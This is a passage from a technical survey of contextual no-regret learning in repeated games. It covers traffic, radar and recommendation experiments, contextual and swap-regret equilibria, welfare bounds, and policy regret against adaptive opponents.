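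Li and colleagues also varied the opponent. One copied the learner's method, another knew the matrix and the learner's current probabilities and always chose the most damaging reply, and a third played a fixed mixed strategy. The methods that estimate payoffs beat the importance-weighted ones in all three cases. A fourth opponent, in a 10-by-5 game, changed its mixed strategy every 50 rounds. Against it, Exp3 averaged a reward of 1.24 per round, with negative rewards in 19.4% of rounds, while optimistic sampling with multiplicative weights averaged 1.55, with negative rewards in 2.5%.

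### Traffic

The standard test bed is a model of the Sioux Falls road network, with 24 junctions and 76 roads. Each of 528 agents sends a fixed amount of traffic from one junction to another and chooses among at most five routes.

In the 2019 experiment, 100 agents learned for 100 rounds while the other 428 always took the shortest route. GP-MW had much lower average regret than Exp3.P and Q-BRI, a method that receives the same feedback as GP-MW and converges to a Nash equilibrium in games of this type. Hedge served as the ideal benchmark. When Sessa and colleagues varied the number of learners, GP-MW kept its lead over Exp3.P and Q-BRI at every number. Congestion fell as more agents learned with Hedge or GP-MW, but not with Exp3.P or Q-BRI, which learned too slowly to reduce it within 100 rounds.

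In the 2020 experiment, Sessa and colleagues added contexts by generating ten profiles of road capacities and drawing one at random in each round. Before choosing a route, an agent saw the capacities of the roads it might use, and afterwards it saw the traffic on them. All agents in a run used the same method, and the results are averages over five runs. The alternatives were GP-MW, RobustLinExp3 (a bandit method that assumes rewards depend roughly linearly on the context), and always taking the route that would be shortest if the roads were empty.

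c.GP-MW led to shorter travel times and less congestion than all three. Its reuse rule, which replays the whole history in the current context, did better than the ball rule, which groups similar contexts. With only ten profiles, the ball rule can form at most ten groups. The experiment therefore did not test contexts that never repeat, the case for which Sessa and colleagues designed the ball rule.

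The design favored learners that use the context. Capacities ranged from zero to 1.2 times normal, so about one road in twelve had less than a tenth of its normal capacity in each profile. On such a road, the same traffic makes the congestion term in the travel-time formula more than 10,000 times its usual size, so no driver could do well while ignoring the changes in capacity. Milder changes would probably have produced a smaller gap.

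Capitaine and colleagues measured contextual regret directly on the same network. Their agents predicted the context from a simulated forecast and learned afterwards what payoff every route would have given, so the experiment tests how agents use contexts but not how they estimate payoffs. The regret of a learner that ignored the context grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while that of their method, POMWU, grew far more slowly. Rounds with a wrong forecast caused a large and growing share of POMWU's regret. To keep the calculation feasible, they simplified the congestion model so that doubling the traffic on a road doubles the congestion instead of multiplying it by 16.

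### What "tenfold fewer samples" means

Li and colleagues' main result is a more than tenfold reduction in rounds relative to Exp3. The gain over GP-MW is smaller. For two applications, they report how many rounds each method needed to reach the same average regret, as a percentage of another method's rounds. The table converts those percentages so that their best method counts as 1.

| Estimate of the missing rewards | Rule for choosing | Radar | Traffic |
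|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic sampling | Regret matching | 1 | 1 |
| Upper confidence bounds | Regret matching | 4 | 1.4 |
| Optimistic sampling | Multiplicative weights | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Upper confidence bounds (GP-MW) | Multiplicative weights | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Importance weighting (Exp3) | Multiplicative weights | 51 | 12.5 |

The traffic game uses the Sioux Falls network with fixed capacities. In the radar game, a radar picks one of three frequencies for each of three parts of a pulse, which gives it 27 actions. A jammer tries to match the frequencies and prefers those the radar used most in its last ten pulses.

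In simulations of two games without contexts, GP-MW reached the chosen regret target in about half as many rounds as Exp3 in the traffic game and about an eighth as many in the radar game. These ratios depend on the target, since the distance between two regret curves can change. Replacing GP-MW's multiplicative weights with regret matching helped more in traffic, while replacing its upper confidence bounds with optimistic sampling helped more in radar, so the experiments don't settle which part to replace first.

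### Films and language models

In the 2019 film experiment, the learner recommended one of 1,682 films and an adversary simultaneously picked one of 943 users. The reward was that user's rating of the film. The adversary picked users at random in one version and with the Hedge algorithm in the other. GP-MW's average regret approached zero in both versions, but that of GP-UCB and StableOpt did not.

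GP-UCB and StableOpt likely failed with random users because they pursue different goals from GP-MW. In this test, GP-UCB looked for the film with the highest possible rating from any user, and StableOpt for the film that does best with the least favorable user. Low regret depends on choosing films that suit the users who actually arrive. Sessa and colleagues blame the two methods' predictable choices, but that can't explain the results with random users, who don't exploit anything. A comparison with a deterministic method that pursued the same goal as GP-MW would have shown how much randomizing matters.

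Recent experiments with language models are close to the contextual setting but do not fully match it. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had a selector choose, in each round, one of ten language models to play a game for it. The context was the game's description and history. The selector never saw the opponent's action, so it received only bandit feedback.

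Simple Thompson sampling, which ignored the context, beat methods that turned the context into a numerical summary or asked a language model to reflect on past rounds. It still earned less than the best single model in hindsight. Variants for changing opponents, including Exp3, did no better. Context helps a learner only if its description captures what affects the payoffs, and a poor description can leave the learner worse off than if it ignored the context.

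Mammadli and colleagues also checked how many runs it takes to compare two models reliably. The share of differences they could detect kept rising until about 150 runs per pairing. They could do only one run of 300 rounds for each selector, so the ranking of selectors is much less certain than the ranking of models.

### How much weight the results can bear

The simulated payoffs suit the kernels by design. The payoffs in the 2019 random games came from the same Gaussian process that GP-MW used as its prior. In the film test, Sessa and colleagues replaced each real rating with the inner product of 15 numbers for the film and 15 for the user, which a linear kernel fits exactly. Travel time in the 2020 experiment is a degree-four polynomial in traffic divided by capacity, and the kernel is also a degree-four polynomial. However, c.GP-MW performed about as well with polynomial kernels of other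 degrees and with a squared exponential kernel. Nobody has published a test of c.GP-MW on payoffs measured in a real game.

The agents also had information that a real player would have to collect. Before the 2019 traffic experiment, Sessa and colleagues tuned the kernel settings on 200 random outcomes, twice the number of rounds the agents went on to play. In 2020 they used 100. They also gave each agent limits for scaling its rewards to between 0 and 1, estimated from 10,000 random outcomes. A driver making one trip a day would need 27 years to gather that many. The standard deviation of the noise in the traffic rewards was only 0.1% of the largest travel time in 2019 and of the reward range in 2020, so those tests provide little evidence about learning from noisy rewards.

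In 2020, Sessa and colleagues set the confidence width to 2 instead of the value in the theorem. Li and colleagues tested the effect of changing the width. With 50 actions and ten million rounds, their formula gives a width of about 4.9, and they also tried roughly 1.1, 0.3 and 0.06. Regret first fell as the width shrank, then rose. So a width below the theoretical one is often sensible, but the best value depends on the game, and a player can't know it before playing.

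No theorem covers the reuse rule's success in this experiment, because every agent saw capacities and could react to them. With only ten random profiles, the capacity of a single road identifies the whole profile, so all agents in effect saw the same context. Sessa and colleagues suggest that the rule did well because contexts were random and each agent depends only on its own roads.

The 2020 experiment also lacked some useful comparisons. It didn't include full-information Hedge, so it can't show how much c.GP-MW lost by having to learn the payoffs. The only bandit method it compared against assumed that capacity has a roughly linear effect, although doubling a road's capacity divides the congestion term by 16. S-Exp3 would have been a natural choice, because with ten contexts and five routes, estimating payoffs does little to improve the regret bounds.

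The experiment also plots average losses and congestion for whole populations of agents. These matter to a traffic planner, but they don't show any agent's contextual regret. Five runs is also a small sample. If the results of single runs are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for their average extends 1.24 standard deviations to either side with five runs and 0.2 with 100.

The best evidence on contextual regret with estimated payoffs comes from Maddux and Kamgarpour's simulations of small random games, in which learners that used the five contexts had lower regret than those that did not.

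### Finding out why a learner fails

A simulation can also show which part of a learner is at fault. Li and colleagues split regret into three parts for their proofs, and the same split works for contextual regret. With $\pi^\star$ the best policy in hindsight and $u_t$ the learner's upper confidence bounds,

$$R_c(T) = \underbrace{\sum_t \big[r_t(\pi^\star(z_t)) - u_t(\pi^\star(z_t))\big]}_{\text{missing optimism}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \big[u_t(\pi^\star(z_t)) - u_t(a_t)\big]}_{\text{choice}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \big[u_t(a_t) - r_t(a_t)\big]}_{\text{overestimation}}.$$

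An experimenter can compute all three sums. Missing optimism should be zero or negative, because a valid upper bound is at least as high as the true reward. If it is positive, the bounds on good actions are too low, and the kernel or the width is wrong. The choice term is the regret of the rule that turns totals into probabilities. Overestimation is the regret that comes from having to learn the payoffs, and it should level off as the data accumulate.

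On three clear mornings in the road example, the other driver takes S twice and then M, so the learning driver would have earned 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 by always taking M. The learning driver takes S on the first morning and M on the other two, and earns $0.5+0.9+0.4=1.8$ instead of 2.2. The upper bounds for M are 0.95, 0.92 and 0.80, and the bound for S on the first morning is 0.70. Missing optimism is −0.47, the choice term is 0.25 and overestimation is 0.62, which add up to the regret of 0.40. Most of the overestimation, 0.40 of the 0.62, comes from the loose bound on sharing road M and would shrink after a few more such trips.

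A quicker check is to give the learner the true payoffs in place of its estimates. If its regret is still high, the fault lies in the rule for choosing actions. With the true payoffs, two roads, two kinds of weather and 10,000 mornings, the separate-weights rule of c.GP-MW can't have a regret above $\sqrt{T|\mathcal{Z}|\ln K} \approx 118$, computed from its action probabilities. A higher figure means that the code has a bug.

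It also helps to compute regret separately for each context, as *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) does in its definition of regret. These regrets add up to the contextual regret. Regret per round should differ between contexts, because the bound on regret per round from choosing actions shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T_z}$ for a context that comes up $T_z$ times. A context seen 100 times may have ten times the regret per round of one seen 10,000 times even if the learner is working correctly.

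| Symptom | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Regret per round stays flat | The learner ignores a context that matters, uses the reuse rule against players who react to the context, or chooses predictably. If missing optimism is positive, it has given up on a good action because the bound was too low. |
| Regret per round falls and then rises | New contexts have started to appear, the payoff function has changed, or the others have moved to actions for which the learner's estimates are too low. |
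| Regret per round differs by context more than the counts explain | The kernel fits some contexts badly, or a ball groups contexts that call for different actions. |

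## What happens when every player learns this way

The regret bounds for c.GP-MW hold whatever the other players do, including when they are also learning. If every player's average contextual regret shrinks, the record of their joint play approaches an equilibrium.

### A route planner that knows the weather

Suppose both drivers in the two-road example have the same payoff table. On a clear morning they do best on different roads, where the driver on M earns 0.9 and the driver on S earns 0.6. If they share a road, each earns 0.4 on M or 0.5 on S. In snow, S is the better road whatever the other driver does, and if both take it, each earns 0.5.

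Now a route planner sends each driver a route every morning. In snow it sends both to S, and in clear weather it tosses a coin to decide who gets M and sends the other to S. Each driver earns 0.75 on average on clear mornings. A driver who ignored the planner would find the other on M half the time, and would earn an average of 0.65 by always taking M on clear mornings or 0.55 by always taking S. In snow, moving to M would cut the driver's reward from 0.5 to 0.3. So neither driver gains by switching to a policy of their own.

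Sessa and colleagues, who give a maps server as their example, call such a planner a contextual coarse correlated equilibrium. It is a rule $\rho$ that assigns to each context a probability distribution over joint actions, such that for every player $i$ and every policy $\pi$,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\rho(z_t)}\,r^i(a,z_t)\;\ge\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\rho(z_t)}\,r^i(\pi(z_t),a^{-i},z_t).$$

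"Correlated" refers to the shared coin toss, which keeps the drivers apart. "Coarse" means a player who opts out of the planner's recommendations must choose its policy before hearing any of them.

Because the inequality averages over contexts, good advice in one context can make up for bad advice in another. Suppose it snows on one morning in four and the planner tosses its coin every morning, whatever the weather. In snow, a driver earns 0.5 by following the planner and would earn 0.6 by always taking S. Over all mornings, though, following earns 0.6875 and the best policy earns only 0.6375, because a driver who leaves the planner also loses its help on clear mornings. The planner is therefore an equilibrium despite its poor advice in snow.

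### Why the record of play is nearly an equilibrium

After $T$ rounds, let $\rho_T(z)$ be the distribution that gives each joint action the frequency with which the players used it in context $z$. For any function $g$ of the joint action and the context,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\rho_T(z_t)}\,g(a,z_t)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}g(a_t,z_t).$$

This holds because the left side counts the average of $g$ in context $z$ once for each of the $T_z$ rounds with that context, which gives the sum on the right.

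Setting $g$ to $r^i(a,z)$ gives what player $i$ earned. Setting it to $r^i(\pi(z),a^{-i},z)$ gives what the player would have earned with policy $\pi$. For the best policy, the difference is $R_c^i(T)/T$. The record therefore meets the equilibrium condition up to an error of

$$\varepsilon=\max_i \frac{R_c^i(T)}{T},$$

or exactly, if no player's regret is positive.

On the four mornings of the road example, one driver always took M and the other took S, M, S and S. The record of play is "M and S" in clear weather and, in snow, "M and M" or "M and S" with equal probability. The first driver's contextual regret was 0.7. The second driver earned 2.1 and would have earned 2.6 by always taking S, so its regret was 0.5. The average regrets per morning are 0.175 and 0.125, so the record is an equilibrium up to an error of 0.175.

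For 10,000 rounds, 100 actions and five contexts, the regret bound for c.GP-MW was 2,543. If all players face a game of that size, the error is at most about 0.25. For the bounds to hold for all $N$ players at once with probability $1-\delta$, each player has to replace $\delta$ with $\delta/N$ in its own bound.

### When contexts arrive at random

The equilibrium condition uses the contexts that actually occurred. The planner that ignores the weather satisfies it only if at least half of the mornings are clear. If it snowed on 40% of the recorded mornings but the true probability of snow is 60%, the planner satisfies the condition on those mornings but not in the long run, when the best policy earns an average of 0.02 more per morning.

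For contexts drawn independently from a fixed distribution $P$, Sessa and colleagues define the equilibrium by the expected reward under $P$. They bound the error of the record, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathcal Z||\mathcal A|)}{2}+\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2T}}+\max_i\frac{R_c^i(T)}{T},$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is here the number of joint actions. The first term under the root does not shrink with $T$. For two drivers, two roads and two kinds of weather, $|\mathcal Z||\mathcal A|=8$, so the bound is above 2 however long the game lasts. Even with $|\mathcal Z||\mathcal A|=2$ it is above 1.17. No deviation can gain more than 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound says nothing.

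The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each of the $(|\mathcal Z||\mathcal A|)^T$ possible records and adds up the failure probabilities. The number of records grows exponentially with $T$, which cancels the exponential decrease in each failure probability.

A simpler argument gives a useful bound. Let $f(z)=T_z/T$ be the observed frequency of context $z$, and let $g(z)$ be the average gain from switching to policy $\pi$ in that context, which lies between $-1$ and 1. Then

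$$\sum_z P(z)g(z)=\sum_z f(z)g(z)+\sum_z\big(P(z)-f(z)\big)g(z)\;\le\;\frac{R_c^i(T)}{T}+\sum_z|P(z)-f(z)|.$$

The last sum depends only on the contexts, not on what anyone did, so there is no need to go through the possible records. The expected value of $|P(z)-f(z)|$ is at most $\sqrt{P(z)/T}$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the expected sum is at most $\sqrt{|\mathcal Z|/T}$. Replacing one of the $T$ contexts changes the sum by at most $2/T$, so McDiarmid's inequality limits how far it can rise above its expected value. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

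$$\varepsilon\le\max_i\frac{R_c^i(T)}{T}+\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal Z|}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{T}}.$$

With 10,000 rounds and $\delta=0.05$, random contexts add 0.047 to the error when there are five contexts and 0.34 when there are 1,000. If there are more contexts than rounds, the bound is useless, but then many of the contexts never appear in the record.

### How well the players do together

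Players can be at an equilibrium and still do badly as a group. Let the welfare $\Gamma(a,z)$ be the sum of all players' rewards, and let OPT be the average welfare if they all followed the jointly best policies. On the two roads, the highest possible welfare is 1.5 on a clear morning and 1.0 on a snowy one.

Sessa and colleagues adapt a condition called smoothness, which the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden introduced. Let $b$ be the best joint action in context $z$. The game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth in that context if, for every joint action $a$,

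$$\sum_i r^i(b^i,a^{-i},z)\;\ge\;\lambda\,\Gamma(b,z)-\mu\,\Gamma(a,z).$$

On the left, each player in turn moves to its part in the best plan while the others stay where they are. In a smooth game, these moves pay well when welfare is low. (The usual definition requires the inequality for every $b$, but the proof uses only the best one.)

Each player earned at least what its part in the best policies would have earned, minus its regret. Adding this up over the players and applying smoothness in every round gives, for the average welfare $W$,

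$$W\ge\lambda\,\text{OPT}-\mu W-\sum_i\frac{R_c^i(T)}{T},\qquad\text{so}\qquad W\ge\frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\,\text{OPT}-\frac{1}{1+\mu}\sum_i\frac{R_c^i(T)}{T}.$$

The equilibrium error depended on the largest regret, but the welfare bound depends on the sum of all players' regrets.

For the two roads, checking all four joint actions gives these constants:

| Weather | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ | Best welfare |
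|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.743 | 0.143 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| Snow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

When the constants vary with the context, the proposition in the 2020 paper uses the largest $\lambda$ and the smallest $\mu$. Here those are 1 and 0, which would guarantee the full optimum, but that guarantee is false. Suppose half the mornings are clear and half are snowy. On clear mornings, each driver independently takes M with probability 2/3. Both roads then give a driver an average payoff of 0.567, so neither driver can gain by switching. On snowy mornings, both take S. Average welfare is 1.067, while OPT is 1.25.

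The proof uses the same constants for every round, so it must take the smallest $\lambda$ and the largest $\mu$ across rounds. With these, the guarantee is 65% of OPT. If each driver still has an average regret of 0.05, the bound is $(0.743\times1.25-0.1)/1.143\approx0.725$.

For games with costs instead of rewards, the same reasoning limits the total cost to $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ times the lowest possible. *Learning in Games* (2016) gives $\lambda=5/3$ and $\mu=1/3$ for traffic games in which each road's cost rises linearly with its load, so total cost is at most 2.5 times the lowest. With a very large number of drivers who each have a negligible effect on traffic, the factor is 1.33. For simultaneous second-price auctions, *Meta-Learning in Games* (2022) lists $\lambda=\mu=1$, which guarantees at least half the best possible welfare. Sessa and colleagues point out that routing games are smooth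 whatever the capacities of the roads, so contexts that change only capacities do not weaken the bound.

Welfare as a percentage of the optimum depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 1 to every reward in the road example doesn't change how the drivers learn, but it raises the independent drivers' clear-weather welfare from 76% of the best to 90%. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) uses such shifts to build two-player traffic games in which the price of anarchy grows without limit. Players who rescale their rewards to between 0 and 1 should therefore measure welfare on the original scale.

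### One bad context

In the reviews that NeurIPS published, one reviewer asked why a single round with poor constants should make the welfare bound bad. If an ice storm on one morning in 1,000 has $\lambda=0.5$ and $\mu=9$, the corrected bound guarantees only 5% of OPT for the whole game. The reviewer later noted that Sessa and colleagues had acknowledged the point but had not offered a better bound.

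Averaging over contexts recovers most of the loss. Let $W_z$ and $\text{OPT}_z$ be the average and best welfare in context $z$, and let $R_z^i$ be player $i$'s regret in the rounds with that context. Applying the smoothness argument to each context separately and weighting the results by frequency gives

$$W\ge\sum_z f(z)\,\frac{\lambda_z}{1+\mu_z}\,\text{OPT}_z-\frac1T\sum_z\sum_i\max\{0,R_z^i\}.$$

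The ice storm now lowers the guarantee by about a thousandth, if the best welfare that morning is similar to that of other mornings. With equal numbers of clear and snowy mornings, the two-road guarantee rises from 65% to 79% of OPT. The actual worst case is 85% of OPT, which occurs when drivers mix independently in clear weather. No equilibrium does worse, because a driver always has a policy that earns at least 0.567 in clear weather and 0.5 in snow.

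This version needs small regret in every context, which small total regret does not ensure. Drivers who follow the planner that ignores the weather can have negative total regret but positive regret in snow. The separate-weights form of c.GP-MW keeps regret small in every context except rare ones, which have little effect on the average. The ball rule and the reuse rule do not guarantee small regret in each context.

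### What the equilibrium does not rule out

Another NeurIPS reviewer observed that the class of equilibria is broad. It even includes foolish behavior. The reviewer also noted that the traffic experiment compared the welfare achieved with that of other methods but not with the optimum.

Piliouras and colleagues give an example with two drivers and two identical roads. A trip costs 1 on an empty road and 2 on a shared one. Each road has an optional detour that adds, say, 0.4 and has no benefit. The drivers swap roads every day, never share one and always take the detour, so each trip costs 1.4. A driver who instead always used one road without the detour would share it with the other driver half the time and average 1.5. Neither driver has any regret, although both would save 0.4 a day by skipping the detour.

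*No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012) had already shown for general games that players without regret can end up using only strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Piliouras and colleagues also construct no-regret methods that play this way forever. Each driver follows a fixed schedule and switches to an ordinary no-regret method if its observed costs differ from those the schedule predicts. These methods are contrived. Under Hedge, the detour's total falls 0.4 further behind every round, so its probability soon becomes negligible, even though the equilibrium concept allows drivers to keep taking it.

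Play may also never settle. In fictitious play, each player chooses the best reply to the other's average past play. *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (2013) describes how play can then cycle forever in Shapley's variant of rock-paper-scissors, although neither player has positive regret in the limit. Piliouras and colleagues construct a six-player game with two actions per player in which a continuous-time form of multiplicative weights moves chaotically from symmetric starting points. The record of play still approaches equilibrium at a rate of $1/T$.

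Large learning rates can cause instability. In one example, a large population of drivers chooses between two identical roads, where the cost of a road is the $p$th power of its share of the traffic. If everyone uses multiplicative weights with the same fixed rate, and that rate is above $2^{p+1}/p$, the even split is unstable and the traffic swings back and forth between the roads. For $p=4$, the threshold is 8, and the average cost approaches 16 times the lowest possible as the rate increases. The drivers have regret, since one who stayed on the same road would incur about half the cost, so the example does not contradict the equilibrium theorem.

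With two actions, the learning rate in c.GP-MW starts at 1.67 and then falls, so it stays below the threshold, which is above 3.7 for every $p$. The even split would therefore be stable if payoffs were known. This result depends on dividing costs by the largest possible congestion. Drivers who divided by a typical travel time would react more strongly and might overshoot.

The record also does not have to be close to a Nash equilibrium, in which players choose independently. The planner's coin toss, for example, is not a Nash equilibrium. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception. In these games, no-regret players each earn their equilibrium value in the long run, as Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) recall in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*.

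### Swap regret

A stronger standard excludes the pointless detour. Swap regret compares the player with the best rule for replacing actions, such as "whenever you took road 1 with the detour, take road 1 without it":

$$R_{\text{swap}}(T)=\max_{\phi:\mathcal A\to\mathcal A}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r_t(\phi(a_t))-r_t(a_t)\big].$$

In the detour example, ordinary regret is $-0.1$ per round and swap regret is $0.4$. If every player's average swap regret tends to zero, the record of play approaches a correlated equilibrium, where no player can gain by deviating even after hearing which action is recommended to it. Low swap regret also protects a learner against opponents who try to exploit it.

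Multiplicative weights alone does not guarantee low swap regret, but a construction by Blum and Mansour does. The player runs one copy of Hedge for each of its $K$ actions. In round $t$, copy $a$ proposes probabilities $q_t^a$, and the player chooses its own probabilities $p_t$ so that

$$p_t=\sum_a p_t(a)\,q_t^a.$$

Copy $a$ then receives the round's rewards multiplied by $p_t(a)$. The player's expected reward equals the sum of the copies' rewards, so its swap regret, computed from its probabilities, is the sum of the copies' ordinary regrets. The proof for Hedge bounds that sum by

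$$\frac{K\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta}{8}\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_a p_t(a)^2\;\le\;\frac{K\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8},$$

which is $\sqrt{(TK\ln K)/2}$ for the best $\eta$. Compared with ordinary regret under full information, the bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt K$. Players who all use suitable variants do much better. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games*, prove that the distance from correlated equilibrium can then shrink at a rate of $1/T$, up to logarithmic factors.

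Capitaine and colleagues allow a different replacement rule in each context and define a matching contextual correlated equilibrium. They prove that the record of play approaches this equilibrium with an error equal to the largest average contextual swap regret. This fixes the problem in the example of the planner who ignores the weather, because a rule can now change the player's actions in snow without changing those in clear weather. They also show how to convert any method with low contextual regret into one with low contextual swap regret, though the bound grows by a factor of $K$. As with POMWU, the players need full-information feedback.

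A player who doesn't know its payoffs could run the Blum–Mansour construction in each context, using the upper confidence bounds of c.GP-MW as rewards. The optimism argument holds for replacement rules as well as for policies, so the learning term stays the same, but the weights term becomes $\sqrt{(T|\mathcal Z|K\ln K)/2}$. For 10,000 rounds, 100 actions and five contexts, that is about 3,390 instead of 480. Reaching the stronger equilibrium this way brings back the $\sqrt K$ dependence that estimating the payoffs had removed, so it is practical mainly in games with few actions.

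Other recent work defines contextual swap regret differently. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), each agent receives a signal, and the benchmark can swap the agent's actions differently for each signal. If such agents have no regret, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium with payments. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) uses a benchmark that can depend on both the action taken and the action a fixed policy suggests. That would suit contexts that never repeat, because the player needs only a limited class of policies, not a rule for every context.

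When players have private information, swap regret can be defined in more than one way, because the same mixed strategy can arise from different lotteries over policies. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues propose profile swap regret for two-player games of this kind. They show that an opponent cannot manipulate a learner if and only if this regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Computing it from a record of play is NP-hard, but they give an efficient algorithm that keeps it of order $\sqrt T$. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) presents a simpler algorithm that also minimizes profile swap regret. When strategies are described by $d$ numbers, this algorithm keeps linear swap regret, which considers only linear replacement rules, to order $d\sqrt T$.

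## When contextual regret is the wrong measure

Swap regret, like contextual regret, holds the other players' moves fixed. This assumption causes little error for one driver among thousands, because nobody changes route because of one car. In a game between two or three players who watch each other closely, it can make a worse strategy look better.

### Low regret and low reward

Two neighbors share a driveway, and each snowy morning both decide whether to shovel it. Each earns 0.6 if both shovel and 0.2 if neither does. If only one shovels, that neighbor earns 0 and the other earns 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs taken from *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026).

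Suppose the neighbor plays tit-for-tat, shovelling on the first morning and then copying the player's previous move. Policy regret is the shortfall against the best fixed action, taking the neighbor's reactions into account. Over 100 mornings, three ways of playing compare as follows.

| The player | Reward | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shovels | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Never shovels | 20.8 | 0 | 39.2 |
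| Alternates, shovelling first | 50.6 | 10.2 | 9.4 |

The player who always shovels has an ordinary regret of 40 because the neighbor also shoveled every morning. Against those 100 moves, staying indoors would have earned 100. But the neighbor would not have shoveled every morning if the player had stayed indoors.

A no-regret learner therefore stops shovelling. With the neighbor's move held fixed, shovelling lowers the player's payoff by 0.4 if the neighbor shovels and by 0.2 if not, so regret is at least 0.2 times the number of mornings on which the player shovels. Hedge with two actions has an expected regret of at most 59 over 10,000 mornings, so it shovels on at most 295 of them on average, and its payoff is no more than about 0.22 a morning. Better payoff estimates would not help, because the calculation already assumes that the player knows every payoff. Contexts would not help either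 if, for example, snow can be light or heavy and staying indoors gives a higher payoff in both cases whatever the neighbor does, because the best policy in hindsight then never shovels.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that a learner can lower its regret either by earning more or by making the alternatives look worse. A learner that provokes its opponent into making every action equally bad has almost no regret.

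### The folk-theorem objection

In the published NeurIPS reviews of the c.GP-MW paper, one reviewer asked why selfish players would use the method. These players see everyone's actions and learn their payoffs, so they know they are in a repeated game and could use strategies that depend on its history.

The reviewer was referring to the folk theorem. In a game that repeats without end, players can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them more than the others could hold it down to. They do this by threatening to punish anyone who departs from the pattern. In the driveway game, the punishment level is 0.2. Suppose both neighbors shovel until one fails to, and then never shovel again. Staying indoors gains 0.4 once and costs 0.4 on every later morning. If the game continues after each morning with probability $q$, shovelling is worthwhile when

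$$\frac{0.6}{1-q} \ge 1 + \frac{0.2\,q}{1-q},$$

which holds for $q \ge 1/2$.

The threat disappears if both know which morning is the last. Neither has a reason to shovel that morning, so neither has a reason to shovel the morning before, and so on back to the first.

The best defense of regret as a measure is that its guarantee needs no assumption about the opponent, while a conditional strategy such as tit-for-tat works only with a partner who responds to it. If the neighbor shovels at random half the time, tit-for-tat earns 0.45 a morning and never shovelling earns 0.6. Over 10,000 mornings, tit-for-tat falls 1,500 short of never shovelling, while Hedge falls at most 59 short.

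Threatening a rival also requires knowing what would lower its payoff, but a player in a contextual game learns only its own payoff function. With three or more players, even computing the lowest payoff that the others can force on one player is NP-hard, a 2008 result that Liu and colleagues cite.

The reply justifies the guarantee, but it doesn't show that no-regret play is the best choice for players who can recognize and trust each other. The reviewer suggested using the method's welfare bounds and the traffic experiment to defend it on cooperative grounds, and comparing it with more cooperative approaches.

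### Counting the others' reactions

Policy regret, which Arora, Dekel and Tewari defined for fixed actions, lets the opponents respond to the alternative. With contexts, the natural version is

$$R_{\text{pol}}(T)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi(z_t),\,a_t^{-i}(\pi),\,z_t\big)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t,a_t^{-i},z_t),$$

where $a_t^{-i}(\pi)$ is what the others would have done in round $t$ if the player had followed $\pi$ from the start.

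No method can keep policy regret small against every opponent. A player with five actions plays some action with probability at least 1/5 in the first round. An opponent can set every later reward to 0 if the player starts with that action and to 1 otherwise. The policy regret is then at least about $T/5$, although the ordinary regret is zero because the player's later actions don't affect the rewards.

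The prospects are better if the opponent reacts only to the player's last $m$ actions, as tit-for-tat does with $m=1$. Arora, Dekel and Tewari divide the game into blocks of $\tau$ rounds. The player repeats one action throughout a block and then gives its bandit algorithm a single number, the average reward over the block. If the algorithm's ordinary regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, the policy regret is at most

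$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

The middle term covers the first $m$ rounds of each block, when the opponent is still reacting to the previous action.

In the driveway game with blocks of 25 mornings, a block of shovelling averages at least 0.576 and a block of staying indoors at most 0.232, so the algorithm's feedback now favours shovelling. For Exp3 and 10,000 mornings, the bound is about 1,260, or 0.13 a morning, which rules out the outcome where the player never shovels and loses 0.4 a morning. With the best block length, the bound grows like $T^{2/3}$, which later work showed is the best possible rate under bandit feedback.

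The player must use the rewards it actually received in a block. c.GP-MW would instead calculate what staying indoors would have earned against a neighbor who shovelled, repeating the mistake the blocks are meant to avoid. With changing contexts, the player also has to keep one policy throughout each block, so the approach is practical only when there are few policies to compare.

Ordinary and policy regret can also conflict. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) describe a game in which a player whose previous two actions were the same earns 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If the previous two actions differed, the player earns 0. They argue that a player who never switches does as well as possible but has large ordinary regret, because switching would earn more in any single round. But a player who switches every second round also averages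 1/2 and has neither kind of regret. The example works if the reward for switching is 0.9 instead of 1. Low policy regret then requires almost never switching, which makes ordinary regret at least about $0.2T$.

They also show that the conflict disappears when both players use stable no-regret methods, whose probabilities barely depend on the last few rounds. Multiplicative weights and Exp3 are both stable. When two such learners play the driveway game, neither shovels in the end, but both have low policy regret because an opponent using multiplicative weights will stop shovelling whatever the player does.

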